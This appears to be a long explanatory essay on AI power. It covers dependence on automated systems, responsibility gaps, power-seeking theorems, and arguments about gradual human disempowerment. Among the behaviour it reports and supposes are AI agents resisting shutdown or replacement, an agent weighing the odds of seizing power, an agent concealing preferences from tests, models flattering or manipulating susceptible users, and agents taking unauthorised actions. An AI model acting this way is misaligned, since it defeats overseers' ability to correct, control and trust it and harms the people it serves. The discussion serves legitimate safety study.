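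Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, thinks that both algorithms and the companies behind them can dominate people. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise, changing his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him. But such a change doesn't by itself show domination, since people also carry umbrellas in case it rains, and the rain doesn't dominate them. Hamilton himself quotes Pettit's view that unjust interference involves a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. An algorithm without intentions could not make such an attempt, though the advertising company could.

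*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes domination as shaping someone's conduct to advance the dominator's own goals, so a system without goals could be an instrument of domination but not a dominator.

Suppose the company goes bankrupt and nobody can alter the model any more, but the agency keeps paying claims according to the model's scores. On this view, the company no longer dominates the claimants. That is awkward, because they may be just as poor and just as unable to get a hearing as before.

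Sparks and Jayaram discuss a theory by Dorothea Gädeke that could explain what is still wrong. In her example, a mugger in a park could overpower either a man or a woman. In a sexist society, however, he would face punishment for attacking the man, while the woman lacks the same standing. Gädeke calls this "systemic domination", and it exists whether or not a mugger ever enters the park. Claimants may similarly have low standing if nobody has to listen to them, whoever controls the model.

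The managers could also still dominate the claimants after the bankruptcy. Even if they can't change the model, they decide whether to keep following its scores and whether to hear appeals. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system cannot dominate anyone because it has no will, so their argument would not cover an AI system that had one.

### Who answers for a wrong refusal?

If the model is a tool, the people behind it should be held responsible for what it does. List assigns responsibility to people who knowingly operate a system, authorise its use or design it. In the agency's case, they would include its managers, the ministers who approved the scheme and the company's engineers.

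The people behind an AI system may not, even together, be fully responsible for what it does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that manufacturers and operators cannot fairly be blamed for a learning machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, and that this leaves a "responsibility gap". Under Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which List uses, such a gap exists when three conditions hold: something that can act, but that we don't hold responsible, does a certain thing; nobody else is fully responsible for it; and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

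Unpredictability is often a weak excuse, and List doubts that it is enough on its own. A company that can't predict its model's scores has more reason to test them. Calling the model an agent doesn't excuse the company either. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) notes that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses Sven Nyholm's related point that AI systems often act jointly with people. The people who supervise the system can then be held responsible for the result.

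This argument is weaker if nobody supervises the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that some autonomous AI agents may have no human operator, and suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself, or a person or company linked to it, accountable. Fourie points to security incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, and says nobody has attributed these to a particular agent. But somebody chose to run those systems, so the lack of attribution does not show that nobody could be held responsible.

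Even if the power belongs to the system, the system isn't necessarily responsible for its effects. A hurricane can do enormous damage without the hurricane or anyone else being to blame. According to List, a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have the information it needs, and control its choices. An AI system could have power by Lazar's test without meeting these conditions.

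The law could hold a system liable without treating it as a moral agent, as Fourie notes it already does with companies. But companies can pay damages, and making the benefits model liable would do little for claimants unless the model also had money or insurance. Doing so might also help the company avoid its own debts.

If power belongs only to the arrangement, everyone involved may escape responsibility. List describes the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List would have held the company itself responsible, as well as any individuals at fault.

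Organisations may not be able to avoid this problem just by changing how they vote. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result from Braham and van Hees about group decisions like the one the three directors made. A procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and what they call "fragmentation" of responsibility only if one person decides everything, which few companies would accept.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or someone legally representing it, is fit to take responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

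List's fallback is strict liability, under which a system's owner or operator pays for the harm it does even if they were not at fault. This would work well in the case of the benefits agency, because a claimant would not have to find out whether the company had skipped its tests or the managers had failed to check the results. Postmasters accused on Horizon's evidence, by contrast, had to find faults in a system whose records other people held.

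The claimant may want more than compensation. Sparks and Jayaram think it matters that people can blame or resent an official who will feel it. With a model, the nearest person to blame may be a designer who never saw her claim and can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the outcome.

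## How does this differ from an AI system that seeks power?

Most writing about dangerous AI concerns systems that, unlike the benefits model, have goals that gaining power would help them achieve. The argument that such systems will seek power is older and better developed than the argument about dependence, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Power as a means to almost anything

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form, instrumental convergence, which holds that some things help with so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch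 the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on survival for its own sake.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that most of the proposed examples, including survival, resources and information, are forms of power or ways of getting it.

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a longer argument on this idea. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out as six claims about the period up to 2070. The first two are that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with faulty goals that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some of the faulty agents will seek power over people in ways that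 have large effects, that this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Many AI systems cannot seek power. In a later essay, Carlsmith says that an agent must make plans and act on them, consider plans that involve seizing power, and care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. The benefits model does not meet the first condition, because it makes no plans.

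### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove part of the argument mathematically. In a simplified version of their example, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a room where the agent can settle permanently in either of two corners. The agent's goal gives each of these three outcomes a score between 0 and 1. We don't know the goal, so we draw each score at random.

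Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. An agent in shutdown has no choices left, so it gets the score for shutdown, which averages 1/2. An agent in the room can pick the better of two corners, and the higher of two random scores averages 2/3, so the room gives it more power. With nine corners to choose from, the average would be 9/10.

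Their full definition also covers agents that keep moving:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total score that the best plan would earn from position s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives the next step relative to the present one. The formula subtracts R(s), the score of the starting position, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average score per step.

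The theorem then compares the doors by counting the goals for which each is better. Suppose each goal assigns the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three resting places in a different order, which gives six possible goals. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in two of them and one of the room's corners gets it in the other four, so the room is the better choice for four of the six goals.

The same reasoning works for any set of scores. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's score with a corner's produces a goal that favours the room, so goals that favour shutdown can never be a majority of the reshuffled versions. Turner and colleagues prove this for a wide range of situations in which one choice offers a copy of the other's options, and possibly more. They conclude that agents that pursue their goals perfectly will tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that such agents will tend to gather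 resources at the expense of others.

The proof covers perfect agents in finite worlds they can observe completely, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. More power is also not always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one route leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the higher-power route is best for just a third of randomly drawn goals.

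### Gaining power without seeking it

Turner and colleagues' measure describes a position, so it applies even if the system in that position has no goal. Suppose the benefits agency could end up paying most people with back pain, some of them, or almost none. While forty assessors decide every claim for themselves, the model's scores don't affect the outcome, and its position has a power of 1/2, the average of a random value between 0 and 1. Once the six remaining assessors pass the scores on unchanged, different scores could produce any of the three outcomes. The highest of three such random values averages 3/4, so the position now has 50% more power.

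The managers caused this increase by dismissing staff. The higher figure shows what an agent with a goal could achieve in the model's place. That is a good reason to care about the model's position, but it is not evidence that the model is such an agent.

The word "seek" can also mislead. Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking if it leads to more power than an alternative would, whatever the reason for the action. A system could therefore seek power in this technical sense without aiming for it.

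Tarsney gives an example of great power that nobody sought. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and they all like mushrooms and green peppers. They are also so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, only because of how the others would respond. An institution that accepts whatever its AI system recommends gives the system much the same kind of power.

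The friends' power does no harm because they want the same pizza. Tarsney notes that power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and stop deferring to each other.

### Would real systems seek power?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals too, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, one would have to show that many AI agents will care so little about such things that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get what they want.

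Thorstad thinks the theorem falls well short of this. It concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent may want a strong position for a harmless purpose, such as saving the whales. The result also depends on how one counts the options. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had eight resting places and the room had two, an agent with a random goal would prefer Dreamland eight times out of ten. Engineers could then make an agent safe by offering it Dreamland. If that seems implausible because any sensible agent would see that the eight places are much alike, then counting places is also a poor way to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

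Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by reshuffling its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many crimes he could commit against her, so most reshuffled versions of his values would favour one of them, but this doesn't mean that he came close to being a criminal. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although we want to know how systems will behave after people have tried to design them well.

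This last point is the strongest objection to the theorem, because companies don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal. But the strength of the objection depends on how well designers succeed. Thorstad himself describes an agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, but put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

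Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He told one that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model understood the aim as a person would, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave during a long task in which nobody asks it such a question.

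Other philosophers still defend the link between goals and power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics, argue from instrumental convergence that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation. Tarsney defends only part of this claim. He shows that an agent with random goals will often be more likely to choose the option that gives it more power, but also that many options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, an agent that is happy with nearly any outcome mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones, so they may choose differently.

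The prediction is stronger for agents within reach of absolute power, because such power would let an agent with almost any goal get what it wants. Even then, Tarsney says, seizing that power might not be worthwhile if the agent is already doing well or if the attempt would sacrifice much of what it wants.

Carlsmith now argues that an AI system's decision whether to seize power depends on how satisfied it is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. He compares the system to an employee who could steal $10 million from her firm with a 50 per cent chance of success. She may decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or is afraid of prison.

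Carlsmith finds the case for expecting AI systems to choose power "much less clear" than the case for expecting them to be capable planners. It is clearest for a system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure, and could probably find a method that didn't violate any scruples it had. He and Thorstad disagree about a good deal, but on both accounts a useful goal is not enough to make an agent seek power, and much depends on how easily the agent could get it.

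### Two problems with different remedies

| | Dependence and trust | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the influence | People act on the system's output and have few other ways to do the work | The system has goals that power would help it achieve |
| Whose actions build it | Mostly those of managers, staff and suppliers | The system's own |
| What happens if an equally good model replaces it | The new model takes over the influence | The attempt stops if the new model has no such goal, though the old one's gains may remain |
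| Evidence that would reveal it | A trial shutdown, the number of people who can do the work, and how often anyone checks the output | Behaviour that changes when the system's own position is at stake |
| Remedy | Keep alternatives and check the output | Change the system's goals or restrict what it can do |

Replacing the model is a particularly useful test. The Pentagon's switch from Claude to its rivals fits the first column, because the Pentagon still relied on AI after the switch.

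The agency could also tell its AI system that it will be replaced next month and see whether its behaviour changes. The scoring model would give each claim the same score as before. A more capable agent that wanted to stay in use might start finding reasons to delay the replacement. However, an agent that knew it was being tested might hide this preference, so good behaviour would be only modest evidence that it had none.

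Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. Even if the software company could prove that its model had no bad goals, the agency would still have six assessors, and its managers would still struggle to go back to human assessors. The model could still be wrong about back pain, and the company could still raise its price. The proof might even make matters worse by giving staff another reason not to check the scores.

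Suppose the agency rehires everyone and reads every file, but also runs an AI agent with bad goals and access to the internet. The agency would not depend on this agent, but the agent could still break into another organisation's computers. In 2026 AI companies reported several incidents in which their agents took unauthorised actions, some against outside organisations, and hiring more assessors at a benefits agency would not have prevented them.

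### When training rewards dependence

Some behaviour falls between the two routes. A system may act in ways that make people depend on it more, without having dependence as a goal, because people keep and copy systems that have this effect. Similarly, flowers attract bees without aiming to, because flowers that attracted more bees left more descendants.

The software company could produce something like this by accident, even if nobody there knows why some versions of its model sell better than others. Suppose one in ten versions gives explanations too brief for assessors to learn from. Agencies that use the brief versions lose their skills faster, and 90 per cent of them renew their contracts, compared with 70 per cent of the others. If the company allocates each new round of contracts in proportion to the renewals each version won in the last, the brief versions' share grows from 10 per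 cent to about 58 per cent after ten rounds.

Something similar has happened with flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users heavily. The company said the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores were good and users who tried it seemed to like it.

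OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter users, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the model was trying to keep them. People rewarded agreeable answers, so training produced more of them. Market pressure can also favor an agreeable model, as when users' protests later persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back.

Experiments suggest that flattery makes people more willing to use an AI model again. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted it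 more and were more willing to use it again.

Willingness to use a chatbot again is not yet dependence, but the result explains how training on users' ratings could favour a model that serves them badly. Sharma and colleagues found high ratings for potentially harmful Claude conversations, which fits this pattern.

It can be hard to tell such a habit from a goal. In work presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else.

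A model that flatters everyone looks like it has a bad habit, but one that manipulates only susceptible people is closer to having a goal, because its behaviour varies with the likely result. Kenton and colleagues' test is whether the model would stop if manipulation no longer led to good ratings and it had the chance to learn this. If it would change only after more training, the goal-directedness lies mainly in the training process, just as a thermostat's lies mainly with its designers. If the model could work this out during a conversation and change its approach, it would itself have something more like a motivation.

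Neither remedy in the table fully addresses this case. An agency that keeps its assessors limits the damage, but the company will keep producing versions that make people rely on them. Searching the model for a desire to be needed may find nothing. The company has to change what it rewards. For instance, it could test whether assessors can still judge a claim correctly without the model, and mark a version down if they can't. A company that earns more from dependent customers has little reason to do this unless those customers ask for it.

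### When one system inherits another's influence

The two routes are most dangerous in combination. Suppose the benefits agency uses its simple scoring model for ten years, and the company then replaces it with a far more capable agent. On its first day, the agent decides nearly every claim and works alongside six assessors who stopped checking long ago, and managers believe they can't do without it. The agent did nothing to gain this position, but if it has bad goals, it can start using the position immediately.

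Dependence can also make seizing power more attractive to a system that weighs the choice as Carlsmith describes. Suppose an agent values continuing its normal work at 60, a successful attempt to seize power at 90 (after allowing for its dislike of what it would have to do), and being shut down at 0. If the agency would shut the agent down after a failed attempt, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than two in three. If the agency can't manage without the agent, it would instead correct the agent and keep it running, which the agent values at 40. Although the agent's goals are the same, the attempt is then worthwhile at any chance above two in five, since 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60.

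Dependence could also make seeking power easier. If people already obey an agent, it might get most of what it wants by being useful and waiting, even if it is unwilling to lie or break into computers.

An AI system's record is hard to interpret because a system with no goals beyond its task will do good work, and so will one that plans to exploit an institution's trust later. If both would almost certainly behave well for the first few years, the institution learns very little from that period about which one it has. The record does show that the system is competent, and competence is usually what persuades an institution to get rid of its alternatives.

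People can take over this influence as well. A criminal who gained control of the company's updates could change who gets paid without touching the agency's own computers. A government that pressured the company, or someone who bought it after a bankruptcy, could do the same. None of them would need to persuade the assessors, who already follow the scores.

Carlsmith calls the general danger "global vulnerability", meaning that people keep their power only because AI systems don't choose to seek it, because people succeed in restricting what the systems can do, or through some combination of the two. An extreme case would be a single system that could easily conquer the world. He thinks we may well be able to avoid that case, but that the broader vulnerability will be much harder to avoid if AI development continues unabated.

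Dependence pushes the world towards relying on AI systems' own choices. Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an AI system's motivations from controlling its options, and notes that societies usually do some of each. For example, they try to prevent crime by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. An institution that can't switch its system off or check its work has given up much of its control over the system's options. It then has to hope that this system and every later version will have good motivations.

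Keeping alternatives is therefore a partial safeguard against power-seeking as well as a remedy for dependence. Forty assessors could not stop an agent from attacking another organisation's computers, but they would make control of the agency itself much less useful to it. They would also make it easier for managers to act on a suspicion. An agency that can return to human assessors within a week can switch its agent off after one worrying incident, even if the agent later turns out to have done nothing wrong, whereas an agency with six assessors would probably wait for proof.

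## Could dependence and trust lead to catastrophe without any hostile aim?

When Horizon and Robodebt went wrong, courts and journalists eventually helped force a change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what might happen if the institutions that correct such mistakes came to depend on AI too. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system sought power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

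### Why institutions look after people

The argument begins with the claim that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. An economy also needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy and educated even when nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues note that household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy and labour's share of it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

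Even dictators need people to staff the police, and police officers can refuse orders. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas themselves, an idea that was disastrous for people might survive.

Kulveit argues in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that civilisation serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to it, so we should expect it to serve them less well once human thinking stops being useful.

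*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that this depends on how well institutions serve people today. If institutions already serve people badly, the feedback that is supposed to correct later problems may be weaker than the argument assumes. The danger would then be closer, though people would also have less influence left to lose.

### A government that no longer needs its taxpayers

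Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A school programme costs 1 billion and raises its pupils' later earnings by 4 billion. If the government collects 40 per cent of those extra earnings, it gets back 1.6 billion, which is 0.6 billion more than it spent. A finance minister would therefore fund the programme even without caring about children.

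Then AI takes over most work. The government still raises 100 billion, but 90 billion now comes from automated firms. The same programme adds only 0.5 billion to earnings and returns 0.2 billion in tax. Ministers will fund it only if they care about the children or want the parents' votes.

Citizens have also lost a way to put pressure on the government. A general strike that halved their tax payments would once have cost it 40 billion a year, and would now cost it 5 billion. In Emerson's terms, the government depends less on its citizens, so they have less power over it. Most of them now live on payments from the government, so it has more power over them. The government now depends on the automated firms, so it will hesitate to do anything that might drive them away.

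The next step in the argument is that AI systems will act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Firms already lobby for weaker pollution rules, for example. If a firm told an AI system to cut costs, the system might find more loopholes and draft better lobbying material than the firm's human staff did, without having any goal beyond lower costs.

Citizens could try to correct the government through other institutions, but the same change has weakened those too. They can boycott a polluting firm, but they now account for less of its sales. They can protest, but an automated police force has fewer officers who might sympathise with them. They can campaign, but AI systems select and write most of the news. Remedies can also backfire. Payments to people without wages prevent poverty but make them more dependent on the government.

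Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and still hold elections, but ministers rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. That is a much larger step than the ones before it, and a government could depend heavily on AI for decades without reaching it.

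### Are oil states a good comparison?

Some governments already rely on money their citizens do not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil exporters are the usual example. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have little reason to look after them.

This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and have given many citizens public jobs and subsidies, but little political say. They look more like cases of relative disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. So a government's source of money seems to affect the outcome but not determine it, and having strong institutions first may help. For a similar reason, *Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive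 to serve their citizens.

The comparison also assumes a government can tax the automated firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the lasting profit from AI is a licence fee paid to foreign owners. Taxes on company profits, robots and computing mostly miss this fee, but a levy collected where the AI is used reaches it. A country that imports its AI might therefore lose its tax income from workers without gaining much from AI. It would be poor and dependent on foreign suppliers, which is a different problem from an oil state's. The simulation compares policies under stated assumptions and is not a forecast.

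### Earlier versions of the worry

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), but gave a different cause. He thinks AI will make it much easier to achieve goals we can measure than goals we can't. For instance, we can easily test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether they helped him decide well.

In Christiano's first scenario, a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. At first the AI may do this by reducing crime. Eventually it does so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, which also improves the figures. People fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures, until the system becomes too complicated for them to follow. They lose influence because their reasoning can't compete with trial and error on a vast scale, even if the economy still needs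 their work.

Christiano's second scenario involves AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce such systems by accident, and they would perform well during training because good performance is a way to gain influence. They would make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from losing them. Dependence makes this power-seeking route easier. Only the first scenario shows how a catastrophe could happen without a hostile aim, though he expects the two to interact.

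In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes, such as wars and economies, that carry on much the same whichever agents perform each part. If one company replaces a ruthless AI manager with a scrupulous one, a rival may take its customers, and the competition continues.

*TASRA* (2023), which Critch wrote with Stuart Russell, applies this to a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is faster. Once these companies can supply one another with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to protect people, and eventually they do harm. Critch later gave a personal estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Few of the steps behind this estimate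 can be measured.

Other writers worry more about people losing their abilities. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) use the term "enfeeblement" for people becoming physically or mentally weaker because AI helps or interferes with them. They fear that weakened institutions would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations, and they suggest tracking abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which people no longer understand how their civilisation works. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) expects a tipping point after which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions, and people gradually lose skills such as critical thinking.

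The colonoscopy studies offer only weak support for this, since the doctors' lapse may have been temporary. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on enfeeblement. In the example of the automated economy, citizens could keep all their intelligence and skill and still lose their influence because nobody needs their work.

### When many institutions fail at once

Dependence could also cause a disaster much faster. Suppose each of ten hospitals relies on an AI system that fails in one week out of a hundred, and the hospitals can cope as long as only one of them has a failure at a time. If the failures are unrelated, two or more hospitals will have failures in the same week about once every four and a half years, and nearly always only two will. If all ten use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, this will happen to all of them about once every two years. Managers couldn't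 tell the two cases apart by checking their own hospital's record, because each hospital has failures equally often in both.

The failure may be hard to notice while it is happening. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that one unusual input can make many similar AI agents reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which looks like independent agreement. A doctor who doubted a recommended dose might call another hospital that uses the same model, get the same figure and feel reassured.

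Dependence on ordinary software has already caused widespread disruption without any hostile aim. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most organisations recovered within days, partly because technicians could delete the bad file by hand.

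Christiano describes a worse version, which he calls a correlated automation failure. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack exposes some AI systems to conditions they were not trained for, and they fail. Their failures disrupt other systems, which fail too. He thinks people would struggle to withstand this unless they had first made a large and expensive effort to depend less on AI.

Such a collapse could kill many people, but it is less clear why the survivors could not rebuild. Christiano answers that powerful, influence-seeking systems would still be around afterwards. Without such systems, something else would have to prevent recovery, such as the loss of the skills needed to grow food or run a power grid.

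Gradual decline could make a sudden collapse more likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a single event triggers a catastrophe. Its model is a flowchart that shows how the steps might connect but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### Votes, property and force

People would still have some power even if nobody needed their work. In response to fears of gradual disempowerment, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the automated country, regardless of who paid the taxes, a party could win an election by promising to bring back human assessors.

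Winning an election might not be enough, because the new ministers would need officials who could carry out the promise. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about how voters would form their opinions and whether a government with automated security forces would respect the result. Still, governments have reasons to obey election results besides fear of a tax strike, including law and habit, though nobody knows how long these would last on their own.

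Property may be a stronger protection, at least for those who have it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, their owners receive all the income from their work. If the systems did earn wages, a government could tax those wages and give the money to people. The notes conclude that wealth would become highly concentrated but that humanity as a whole would not lose it.

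But ownership doesn't always bring control. Christiano imagines investors whose AI advisers mislead them into thinking they are affecting the world. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can lose power to other people, but not that all of them could lose it to machines.

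Whether power ends up with nobody or with a few hundred rich people makes a large difference to the argument, because those few hundred would have aims of their own and could decide to change course. It may matter little to someone who owns no shares.

### Would the owners stop it?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* doubts that the leaders of the main AI companies and countries would let themselves lose control. There may be only a few dozen of these leaders, and if their AI systems are honest, the systems will warn them of what is coming and they can agree to slow down. The paper estimates that everyone being disempowered by AI that does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power, or as a catastrophe caused by AI with bad goals.

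The notes compare the leaders' situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement but both do better if they keep it. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both keep people in charge of important decisions. If one breaks the agreement it earns 5 that year, and afterwards both earn only 1 a year. Keeping the agreement pays if the chance that the competition continues for another year is at least one in two:

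3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 1/2

Here p is the chance that the companies compete for another year, so cooperation looks easy if both expect to compete for a long time. It is harder if one year's lead could win the whole market, or if neither company can see how much the other has delegated to AI.

More competitors would also make agreement harder. One version of the argument in the notes, which their author finds more convincing than expected, involves about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting the models. In this scenario, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and those who object invest less in AI and fall behind, so leaders could lose control without ever deciding to give it up.

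*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI companies are delegating more and more of their research and development to AI agents. It predicts that competition will push companies to delegate decisions about safety and release as well, until no person is left in the loop. If this prediction is right, some of the people best placed to stop the drift towards dependence on AI are contributing to it.

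### What past automation can tell us

Machines have replaced human work for more than two centuries, and most people have become far better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complicated ones, whereas AI might eventually do nearly all of those too.

We could not tell from rising wages which is happening. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before full automation. Both sides could therefore expect early wage growth. This makes the argument hard to test early, which is a reason to be cautious about both the argument and AI.

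It also lacks a timetable. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the idea still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, political movements and conflicts that usually accompany great social changes. People may also react before the technology arrives, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". His historical examples show that people can change the course of a technology, but he doesn't estimate how often they succeed, and a violent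 reaction could itself be a disaster.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken. That weakening could determine whether people keep any influence. Suppose that each year automation removes 5 per cent of people's remaining influence, and people win back 4 per cent of what they have lost. Their influence eventually settles at about 44 per cent of its original level. Now suppose that winning influence back takes influence, so the recovery rate falls in proportion, and people with half their original influence win back only 2 per cent of their losses each year. Automation then always removes more than people recover, and their influence falls towards zero.

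If people could win back 10 per cent instead of 4, their influence would settle at about 67 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly people respond and on whether losing influence makes them less able to respond, neither of which anyone has measured.

### Would losing influence be a catastrophe?

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI systems could gain illegitimate power over people (domination), people could lose the ability to build good lives (incapacitation), or humanity could lose its say in the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement). In one scenario he imagines, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, but they have no say over most of civilisation because AI systems control the rest of the galaxy.

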